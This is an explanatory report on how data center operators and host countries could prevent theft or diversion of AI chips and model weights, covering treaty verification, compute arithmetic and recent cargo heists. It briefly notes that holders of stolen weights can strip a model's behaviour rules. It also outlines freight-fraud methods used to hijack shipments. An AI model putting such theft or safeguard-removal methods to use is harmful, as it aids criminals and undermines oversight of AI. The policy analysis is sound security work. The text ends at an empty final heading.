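# How data center operators and host countries can cooperate to prevent theft of AI chips and model weights

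## What can be stolen from an AI data center, and who must cooperate to protect it?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run large AI models. It differs from other data centers in its AI chips, which are processors built for that work, such as Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers usually mount eight or more of these chips in a server. Technicians install the servers in metal cabinets called racks and connect the racks with fast network links so that thousands of chips can share one computation. Customers send in work and receive results over other links, which connect the data center to the internet.

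The rest of the site serves the racks. It has power and cooling plants, a loading dock where new hardware comes in and broken hardware goes out, and guards, technicians and visiting contractors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of chips in the data centers behind advanced models at tens of thousands. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives hundreds of thousands for the largest clusters.

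An AI data center holds three things a thief might want: the chips, the weights of trained models, and the methods developers used to build those models. Neither the company that runs the site (the operator) nor the country where it is located (the host country) can guard all of this alone, so several proposals would have them work together.

### What a thief gains

A thief can sell a stolen AI chip, or use its computing power to train a new model or run one that is free to download. The chip itself won't contain a model, because its memory is erased when it loses power, but the storage drives in the same server may still hold valuable data.

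Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. The American research organization RAND (2024) wrote a long report on the theft of weights because they condense nearly all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At those 2024 prices, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also avoids any restrictions and monitoring that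 the developer applies to customers. Copying the weights leaves the developer's own file in place, so nothing looks missing.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how for building AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives as examples new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Their value lies in the computing power they save. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals a year's worth of progress can in principle do the same work with about a third of the chips.

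Stolen secrets and stolen weights are useful to a thief in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. A stolen method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they could still sell it to someone better equipped.

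A thief needs chips to use stolen weights or secrets. The three targets also differ in how much of the danger lies inside the data center. Chips in service sit in racks, and weights sit on servers. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, far too much to memorize. Secrets are spread across laptops, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some can be passed on in a short conversation. Perfect security at the data center would protect the chips well and the weights in part. It would do little for the secrets, beyond protecting the training code stored there and whatever a thief could work out from the weights.

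### The parties

The operator of a data center often owns neither the chips in it nor the models that run on them. At a campus in Sines, Portugal, several companies divide these roles. Start Campus provides the site. Peck, in *Start Campus, Nscale to deploy NVIDIA Blackwell in the EU*, describes it as a designer, builder and operator of data centers. Nscale, a British company, supplies the chips. According to *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026), Nscale will install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there from late 2027, in addition to roughly 12,600 of an earlier type in the first building. Microsoft will use the capacity to serve its own customers. Portugal is the host country, and the United States is the exporting country, whose export law governs the chips.

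That makes five parties with a stake in the same racks. There may be more, because a customer of Microsoft could run its own model there, and a lender or leasing company can hold legal title to the hardware in deals of this kind. The hardware is quite compact. Nscale (2026) says the Rubin system is Nvidia's NVL72, which holds 72 chips per rack, so the whole 2027 delivery would fill a little over 900 racks.

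A treaty adds another party, a rival state that has promised to limit its own AI development and wants proof that the host country is doing the same.

Each of these parties controls something that the others need. The operator controls physical access to the site and the model's developer controls access to the weights, so carelessness by either can undo the other's work. Heim and colleagues similarly describe the security efforts of cloud companies and their customers as complementary. IAPS found that some of the most urgent gaps occur where several vendors and providers share responsibility for defense. According to IAPS, governments also have a reason to take part, because a private firm is likely to spend too little on preventing a breach when some of the damage would fall on national security and other companies.

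### Theft and other losses

People use "chip theft" loosely for several different events, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

In *outside theft*, the familiar case, burglars enter the building, a gang hijacks a delivery, or hackers copy the weights over the network. RAND's list of ways to reach a model's weights includes armed break-ins and bypassing physical access controls, as well as software attacks.

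*Insider theft* has the same result, but the thief already has a badge or password. The thief may be a technician who steals parts or a researcher who copies files, acting alone or under pressure from someone else. RAND lists methods including bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Diversion means moving chips to an undeclared place or user, with or without the owner's consent. This includes theft, but much of it is *diversion by the owner*, in which a company buys chips lawfully, declares that they will stay in one country, and ships them to another. Guards at the loading dock will let the shipment through because the owner has authorized it and the paperwork is in order.

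*Seizure by the state* happens when the host country takes chips or weights by law or by force. RAND lists military takeover as an attack route. It also warns that organizations will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

Operators routinely rent out computing power over the internet, so a customer whom export law bars from buying chips may still be able to rent them on another continent, directly or through a front company. Inspectors could not detect this *remote use* by counting chips, because the chips never leave their racks.

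One can expect the operator to be a willing and competent ally only against outside theft and insider theft, because only these are thefts from the operator. In a case of diversion, the operator may be the owner's accomplice or the owner itself. In a seizure, the operator is a victim but has no one to call for help, because the police answer to the state carrying out the seizure. Locks and cameras do not prevent remote use. The remedy is to check who the customers are, as banks do, which is one of the duties that Heim and colleagues propose for companies that rent out computing power.

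### Two settings for cooperation

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the fullest case for joint protection of chips. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though they present its views as their own. The report is dated November 2024 and appeared on a public preprint server in June 2025.

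The setting is an international agreement to limit AI development. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new models, neither would take the other's word for it. Each would need to know where the other's AI chips are, because unmonitored chips could be used for a secret project. In the low-technology version of the scheme, each country declares its data centers and the chips in them, inspectors visit and count a random sample, and a registry records who owns what and where. Someone must then make sure that the declared chips stay where they are. Security against theft matters here because a foreign government could not tell whether ten thousand missing chips had been stolen or had been moved to a hidden site and falsely reported as stolen.

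The other setting, export controls, is already in force. The exporting country decides who may buy advanced chips and wants them kept from barred users, whether those are foreign armies, particular companies or whole countries. The operator is a customer that could lose its license. The exporting country cares about theft because a chip stolen from a licensed site can reach the same barred users as a smuggled one. IAPS expects the problem to grow, since limits on energy and permits will push many new data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It recommends a common security standard for AI data centers, which governments could write into their export requirements.

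Scher and Thiergart treat export controls partly as an alternative to a treaty. If the controls held and American companies protected their model weights very well, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law and might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term. They also think controls would help any treaty, because fewer countries would have to sign if fewer held large numbers of chips.

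The same fence, cameras and records could serve both export controls and a treaty, but different parties would have to be convinced. An exporting country mostly deals with operators in friendly or neutral states and can refuse the next shipment if something looks wrong. A treaty partner has to convince an adversary, which will assume the operator and the host country may be cheating together.

Scher and Thiergart's proposal takes up one row in a table of measures for locating chips, alongside registries, inspections and the monitoring of exits. It reads, "Data center operators and their countries collaborate to boost data center security." They write that this would ideally also prevent the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets, but they focus on chip theft because that part of their report aims to establish where the chips are. They judge chip theft "probably much easier" to prevent,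 and add that current security may be enough if there is international collaboration. The row doesn't specify who would pay, who would inspect, or what the collaboration would involve day to day.

Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but shared among the world's major powers. They also assume that the attackers are the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evading the agreement. This second assumption is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that current security may suffice, because a state that wants to move chips out of a data center on its own soil doesn't need to break in. Whether current security is enough therefore depends heavily on what "international collaboration" involves.

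### Grading attackers and defenses

Scher and Thiergart describe an attacker's strength using a scale from RAND. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each of the five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the class of attack it should stop.

| Attacker class | Who it includes | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
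|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
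| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

RAND's security levels offer weaker assurances toward the top of the scale. RAND defines SL1 as a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations of the highest class. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 attacks a year, so a defense that stops most of them will still sometimes fail.

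RAND drew up the security levels for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel set for algorithmic secrets, and they point out that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets. Neither report sets levels for chips. The attacker classes apply reasonably well to chip theft, since a group with $10 million and a hundred specialists could use burglary and bribery as easily as software. The security levels are less applicable because many of the measures behind them, such as encryption and limits on how fast data can leave a server, don't stop someone from carrying chips out of the building.

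## Why is chip theft the central concern, and is it easier to prevent than weight theft?

Scher and Thiergart claim that chip theft matters most, at least to a government trying to establish where the world's AI chips are. They also claim that operators can prevent chip theft more easily than weight theft. Either claim could be true without the other. Much of the reason operators can hope to prevent chip theft is that servers are heavy and awkward to steal.

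### Why a missing chip matters

Governments that have agreed to cap training runs can't photograph the absence of a secret project, so Scher and Thiergart propose to infer it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A large training run needs thousands of AI chips.
2. Governments know where nearly all AI chips are.
3. They can verify that the chips they know about are doing permitted work.
4. Therefore nobody has enough spare chips for a large secret run.

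Chip theft undermines step 2. In the low-technology version of the scheme, inspectors establish where the chips are once, then rely on cameras, fences and records to make sure they stay there. If someone removes a thousand chips unnoticed, the registry still lists them in their racks, so the conclusion still appears to follow.

The same step also fails if a country never declares some of its chips, or makes new ones in an unregistered factory. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of relevant chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the internet forum LessWrong, describes how rival states could check what each other's chips are doing. A reader objected that this scheme also fails if a government and its companies can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. The person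 who replied agreed, called the problem very important, and suggested that its solutions are more political than technical.

Better security at declared data centers doesn't help with undeclared chips or secret factories. Chip theft may be the central concern among the problems operators can address, but it isn't necessarily the largest gap in a treaty.

Instead of counting chips, a government could look for secret data centers using satellite images or records of power use. Scher and Thiergart think this would help but advise against relying on it, because a secret data center may not stand out. They say 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts. Chips also deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so a given amount of computing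 becomes easier to hide.

A search for data centers would mostly find ones that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80 percent of the industry's power went to other work. Some of the buildings may also house classified government networks that a state would be reluctant to open to foreigners. But AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so governments can track new chips from the time they are made.

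Chips are hard to find once they go missing from the records. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear materials, but chips don't give off radiation that a detector can pick up, as nuclear materials do, and from a distance they look like any other computers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that a data center with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A government that loses track of 1,000 chips therefore can't count on recovering them, so it has to keep chips from leaving or notice very quickly when they have gone.

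### How small a theft matters

The inference above refers to "nearly all" chips. How many a treaty could lose and still work depends on how much computing it permits. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty with specific limits. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site.

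A short formula connects these limits to a number of stolen chips:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 of them perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the speed, which would cut the time to about 12 days.

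The table applies the slower assumptions to a range of ceilings. The last two rows are hypothetical and show what a more permissive treaty would mean.

| Total training FLOP | Role in the draft agreement | Time for 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring start here | 7 hours | About 3 |
| 10²³ | Ceiling for further training of older models | 3 days | About 32 |
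| 10²⁴ | Ceiling for new models | 29 days | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | None | 290 days | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | None | 8 years | About 32,000 |

Smaller thefts matter more when the compute ceiling is lower. To exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP quickly, a thief would have to steal about 4,000 eight-chip servers, and it is hard to imagine an operator failing to notice. Lowering the ceiling to 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the number of servers needed to about 40.

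Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Scher and Thiergart guessed in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips. An inventory that accounted for 99.9 percent of them would still miss enough to exceed the draft's ceiling within a month. The draft has countries update their chip registers every 90 days, but 1,000 H100s stolen the day after an update could pass the ceiling three times over before the next one. Registers alone would be far too slow, so the draft also requires continuous on-site monitoring.

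The limit of 16 H100s follows from the same arithmetic. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, a wait they consider impractical enough to deter people. They also wanted a limit that wouldn't affect hobbyists, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

But the formula overestimates what a thief could do, because it assumes that the stolen chips run without interruption, on a good network, for engineers who get everything right the first time. The result would also be modest by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need and because better methods will achieve more with the same amount of computing. Anyone who thinks the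 ceiling is far too cautious also has less reason to worry about the loss of a thousand chips.

### Removing a chip and copying a file

Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and takes up about 0.15 cubic meters. A thousand chips fill 125 of these servers, which together weigh about 16 tonnes and occupy some 19 cubic meters before packing. Stealing them takes a large truck, a loading dock and a crew with lifting equipment. Thieves could save weight by taking only the chip modules, but they would spend much longer in front of the cameras and would need compatible servers to run the modules. The load shrinks with each generation of chips, however. A few hundred of the latest ones match 1,000 H100s, and the draft agreement counts in H100-equivalents, so those few hundred would count as 1,000.

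A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a solid-state drive that weighs around 10 grams and is about the size of a stick of gum. A thief may not need a drive, because they can also copy the weights out over the network, and a data center that serves customers can't simply disconnect from it.

Chip theft is also easier to detect than weight theft. A removed server leaves an empty space in the rack and stops responding to the operator's monitoring software, whereas copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. An operator may therefore not notice weight theft for months, if ever.

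Late discovery also does less harm when the stolen goods are chips. A government that learns of a theft of 1,000 H100s a day later still has weeks before the thieves could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and it can use that time to search, make arrests or put pressure on another state. A day after stealing weights, a thief may already have made ten more copies. Chip security can therefore tolerate an occasional failure if somebody notices in time, while weight security has to prevent the first copy. This seems to be the best reason for ranking chip theft as the easier problem, and it doesn't depend on how heavy servers are.

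It also explains why chip security is easier to audit. Scher and Thiergart list auditing data center security as a separate task, and say that checking the protection of chips may be easy, while checking the much higher level of security that weights need may be harder. An auditor can count the chips to see whether a site still has them, but for weights has to judge whether the software, hardware and staff contain a weakness that a very capable attacker could find. A clean record proves little, because a successful theft might have left no trace. The auditor would also have to decide what to measure the site against, since, as IAPS points out, no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers.

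### How much the ratings are worth

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each measure in their report and estimate how quickly the world could design and implement it. They rate securing data centers against chip theft "High", which means they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than one year. They rate auditing data center security "Medium", which means it needs some innovation but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They estimate that the world could design and implement these audits in one to four years.

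These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Scher and Thiergart assume the enormous political will described earlier, and they treat the work of the thousands of people needed for many of the measures as easy. They call these assumptions very optimistic. They also have low confidence in most of the ratings and describe them as quick, preliminary estimates. They list no earlier research on securing chips against theft, though they do for many other measures. Their suggestion that current security may be enough, given international collaboration, is likewise a plausible guess by two people who know the subject, and they report no test of it.

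The outlook for protecting weights has changed since 2024, when Scher and Thiergart expected that securing them against the most capable states could take many years. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of around 40 people that she leads with Phil Reiner, the head of another policy institute. It aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5, the top of RAND's scale, within three years. That is still at least three times the estimate for chips, and it covers only making the option available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, says that SL5 sites can be built now with proven technologies.

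RAND's claim makes the difference in difficulty between preventing chip theft and preventing weight theft smaller, but doesn't eliminate it. The claim applies to new, purpose-built sites that run finished models, for uses such as national security and emergency response. Developers also have to protect weights during training and research, when many more people and programs need access to them, and most existing data centers weren't built with such attackers in mind. For chips, Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could largely keep their existing fences and cameras, as long as other parties can watch the monitors too.

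Much of the argument depends on that proviso, because a government that controls the guards, the trucks and the roads can easily move sixteen tonnes of servers. The theft would still leave a gap in the racks, but that helps only if someone outside the government's control can see it.

### Objections to putting chips first

Guarding chips makes sense as long as dangerous AI requires a lot of them, but better algorithms reduce the number needed. Both reports by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assume the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 330 next year and about 12 in four years, few enough to go unmonitored under the draft agreement. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing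 needed by a factor of about seven.

Better algorithms make chip theft more serious in the short run, because each stolen chip can do more. In the long run they undermine the whole approach, because guarding data centers would be pointless if ordinary consumer computers could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning much of the research that produces better algorithms and letting the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds. They dislike the research ban but see no alternative.

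But better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so large operators may keep the most capable models even as small ones catch up with last year's. A treaty concerned only with the most advanced models of the day could therefore tolerate a somewhat larger loss of chips than one concerned with a fixed level of danger. Under either treaty, algorithmic secrets deserve more attention than they get when only chips and weights are compared. Someone who owns 1,000 chips and steals a year's worth of better methods gains about as much as if they had stolen 2,000 more chips.

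Another difficulty is that the chips for a training run no longer need to be in one place. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and researchers have found ways for distant sites to train one model together while exchanging data less often. Scher and Thiergart consider splitting a run that would normally need 100,000 H100s in one data center across 20 sites with 5,000 each. They think a state intent on cheating could easily afford the split if it added 30 percent to the cost.

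This is a reason to track chips rather than search for secret data centers, since small sites are harder to find. But it also makes theft easier to disguise. A thief could take 50 chips from each of 20 data centers and never bring them together in one place. Each loss might pass for breakage or a clerical error. Guards would have to protect many small sites as carefully as a few large ones, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart favor concentrating chips in fewer places.

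Distributed training also makes it possible to build an illegal cluster without stealing chips. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 63 such sets would make 1,008 chips. The draft would treat these sets as a single illegal cluster if their owners linked them, but inspectors would first have to discover the link. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain once countries have registered the larger clusters. If they are wrong, preventing all theft from declared sites would give little assurance that no one is running an illegal cluster.

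Stolen weights are the most direct challenge to the ranking, because they give the thief a finished model without a training run. A ceiling on training doesn't stop someone from running a model that has already passed it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A trillion-parameter model compressed to one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would fit and leave some memory for computation. A thief could therefore run a stolen model of that size on hardware that the treaty doesn't require anyone to declare.

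The thief could also change the model. Developers train their models to follow written rules of behavior, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, no existing defense stops a determined attacker who holds the weights from getting around those rules. Having only sixteen chips would limit the damage somewhat, because it would limit how many users the thief could serve or how many copies could run at once. Running the model on a large scale would take more chips, so tracking chips would still help, but it wouldn't make the theft harmless.

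### When weights should come first

Whether weight theft matters more than chip theft depends mainly on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one does, and its developer has kept the weights private, protecting them should come first. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That means tracking every copy. Scher and Thiergart describe keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centers as one promising way to do this, and warn that monitoring how the model is used may be impossible without strong weight security. A single stolen copy undermines control over use much as a thousand stolen chips undermine a cap on training.

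An exporting country that wants to stay ahead of a rival with plenty of chips should also put protecting weights first. A state with 100,000 chips adds 1 percent to its supply by stealing another 1,000, but a stolen model could spare it a training run and perhaps a year of work. Protecting chips should come first against a buyer that has very few, because weights are of limited use without hardware.

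A developer spending its own money has a similar reason to prioritize protecting weights. At the 2025 price, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, and their owner can insure and replace them. RAND reported a training cost for Gemini Ultra of more than six times that amount. Once a competitor has the model, the developer can't undo the loss.

Under a cap on new training, preventing chip theft matters more than preventing weight theft, as long as the models that already exist are tolerable. The draft agreement depends on that condition. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Data centers can't take those weights back, but a treaty can still limit how far people develop them, because large-scale further training requires chips.

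## How are AI chips stolen or diverted today?

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. A factory, usually in Taiwan, makes the chip, and a server maker such as the American company Super Micro builds it into a server. Trucks and planes carry it between these companies and on to a data center, often with a stop in a warehouse. Some years later, the data center operator replaces the server and sells or scraps the old one.

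Many public reports describe thefts from warehouses and trucks, and court cases describe much larger losses after a lawful sale. Public reports of thefts from chip factories or from the racks of working data centers are very hard to find.

### Warehouses, yards and airports

In December 2024, thieves stole more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a warehouse in Burlingame, near San Francisco, the day before the chips were due at a Super Micro facility in San Jose. The timing suggests that the thieves knew the delivery schedule. Federal prosecutors have since charged six men from Southern California with this theft and several others. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) reports that prosecutors allege the group stole as much as $22 million in goods, including Apple products. A 2022 raid on the home of two of the men found a pneumatic jack,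 radio jammers, walkie-talkies and several hundred thousand dollars in cash.

The Burlingame chips were on their way to a company that builds servers, so many of them were probably still separate parts. Thieves who steal chips before assembly don't have to move 130-kilogram servers. At the 2025 price of an H100, $7 million would buy about 225 chips.

Freight yards can be even easier to rob than warehouses. In July 2025 a trailer with $15 million of AMD and Apple goods reached a small trucking company's lot in Reno, Nevada, after closing time. The lot reportedly had no fence or guards. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* describes security footage of thieves hitching their own tractor to the trailer and driving off. Nobody noticed until a manager arrived the next morning. Much of the load was on its way to retail stores, so it may have held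 no AI chips, but the thieves could have taken a trailer full of AI servers just as easily.

Airports, like data centers, are vulnerable to theft by insiders. Two pallets of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, disappeared from Guarulhos airport in São Paulo a day after clearing customs. Brazilian police suspect two forklift operators of removing the pallets and a third employee of helping them get past the electronic controls. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, which recounts the case, says one of the cards later appeared on a Brazilian online marketplace, and the serial number in the seller's photographs linked it to the missing shipment. The rest of the cards are still missing.

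### On the road

WIRED reported in August 2026 that two trucks carrying data center equipment from Silicon Valley to Southern California had vanished after other drivers hit their escort cars (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings*, 2026). In one case, a driver hit the escort car from behind and fled. In the other, a driver nudged the escort car into a spin, a maneuver police use to end chases. Neither truck stopped after its escort was hit.

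WIRED's main source was Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now investigates cargo crime. He cited ongoing investigations and gave too little detail for WIRED to identify the cases. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* notes that WIRED couldn't confirm the cases with five law enforcement agencies, although two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks.

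NBC News, which also interviewed Pachuca, described two thefts very similar to those WIRED reported. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* gives the details from NBC's investigation. One trailer, whose escorts included off-duty police officers, was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia. Another was carrying about $10 million of server rack components from California to Texas. The destinations differ from WIRED's, but the methods match and the same investigator discussed both pairs, so these may well be the same two thefts, and it is safer not to count them twice.

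NBC put the value of data center equipment stolen in transit since June 2026 at more than $100 million. *$111M Semiconductor Heist Used Escort Cutoff, Fake Reroutes*, from the trucking trade site Carrier Atlas, reports a single $111 million theft in which thieves blocked the escorts and sent the drivers false instructions to deliver to another warehouse. This case may overlap with those NBC and WIRED reported, and the figure needs confirmation before being added to any total.

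Most thieves don't need to ram anybody, because they can persuade a freight company to hand over the load. A common method works like this:

1. The thieves post a fake shipment on an online freight marketplace, or send a phishing email, and use a malicious link to get into the account of a freight broker or trucking company.
2. From that account they look for valuable shipments and bid to carry one in the company's name.
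3. They send a driver to collect it, who may be an accomplice with false papers or an honest trucker who believes the job is real.
4. They move the cargo to another vehicle and sell it.

Thieves can also buy a motor carrier number, the federal registration that identifies a trucking company, from a legitimate business, which makes them appear to have years of good service. According to TechSpot, Pachuca said both trucks in the escort cases were using recently sold numbers. He and the two others who had heard of the attacks suspect the drivers took part.

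Tracking devices have a mixed record. The Texas-bound truck was sending its position to a tracking app, but investigators found that someone had apparently faked the coordinates. In the Washington Post, Frankel described a fake driver who collected a $31 million load and agreed to let the shipper track his phone. The signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso, and the trailer turned up empty days later in Irwindale, California. A tracker did lead police in Illinois to a stolen trailer of copper wire, even though the thieves had changed its license plate. Kundu, in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*, says this tracker was embedded in the trailer. Trackers that thieves don't know about or can't easily remove are probably more useful than tracking a driver's phone.

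The best statistics come from CargoNet, a business of the data company Verisk that collects reports of cargo theft. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) counts 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier. But estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million because several thefts were worth millions of dollars each. Incidents in which an impostor collects the goods fell only slightly, from 165 to 158. The figures cover all kinds of cargo, including copper and seafood, and Verisk gives no separate total for AI hardware. Adding them to NBC's total would count some thefts twice, because both include June.

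Verisk names computer equipment for businesses as a favorite target of thieves. It says shipments worth several million dollars often travel as ordinary dry freight with standard security.

### How much of the stolen equipment is AI chips?

Most accounts of individual stolen loads mention equipment other than AI chips or are vague about the contents, even though news reports often describe these incidents as AI chip thefts. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* points out that NBC didn't mention GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips. The article doesn't describe the contents of the largest load it covers, $38 million worth of gear stolen in Reno in 2026.

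| Load | Reported value | Reported contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen in Reno, 2026 | $38 million | Not given | Tom's Hardware |
| Lost after El Paso | $31 million | 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules | Frankel |
| Bound for Georgia | $13 million | Server equipment | IBTimes UK |
| Bound for Texas | About $10 million | Server rack components | IBTimes UK |
| Mississippi to Texas, April 2026 | Not given | 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules | TechSpot |
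| Recovered in California, June 2026 | $550,000 | Eight pallets of network switches made for Meta | TechSpot |

The load of 40 AI server racks probably consisted of racks that were empty, only partly filled, or held cheaper machines. Even if the memory modules were worth nothing, $31 million would come to only $775,000 per rack. A single eight-chip server of the latest type costs about $550,000 in the United States, and a full rack would normally hold several.

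The theft of cables and switches can delay a data center by weeks, but nobody can use them to train a secret model without chips. For a government trying to track computing power, the $100 million figure is therefore an upper limit on the relevant losses from the thefts NBC described, and chips could account for a small fraction of it. The thefts still show how easily criminals can take a truckload of valuable equipment, including chips.

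Thieves don't always know what they are taking. In September 2026, someone stole two trailers with Nvidia logos from outside a warehouse in Fremont, California. The trailers belonged to a company testing self-driving trucks, and HotHardware's *Thieves Chase GPU Paydirt In NVIDIA Trailer Heist* reports that they held 40,000 pounds of sand.

### Why stolen servers are worth so much

Thieves usually have to sell at a steep discount because buyers know or suspect the goods are stolen. Export controls have changed this for AI servers. Nvidia's DGX B300, an eight-chip server, sells on the Chinese black market for more than $1.1 million, about twice the American price of $550,000. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 chip have tripled in price. The black-market price of a smaller Nvidia product, the RTX 6000 Pro, more than doubled in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial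 Times report cited in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Smugglers and dealers take a share of the $1.1 million, but the thief paid nothing for the server and can profit at prices at which a legitimate dealer would lose money. Export controls keep chips from some buyers but raise the reward for anyone who can get around them. A treaty that made unmonitored chips scarce everywhere would probably raise that reward further.

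The number of stolen chips that leave the United States is uncertain. Scott Cornell, chair of the American branch of a cargo security association, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas. Freight investigators told WIRED that some stolen components had sent location signals from abroad. However, IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established where particular stolen shipments went.

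In April 2025, police at Los Angeles International Airport found $2.7 million worth of stolen bitcoin-mining computers about to be loaded onto a plane for Hong Kong (Witkowski, 2025, *LAPD recovers nearly $4 million in stolen freight*). Mining computers can't train AI models, but thieves could ship stolen AI servers by the same route.

### What one truckload could train

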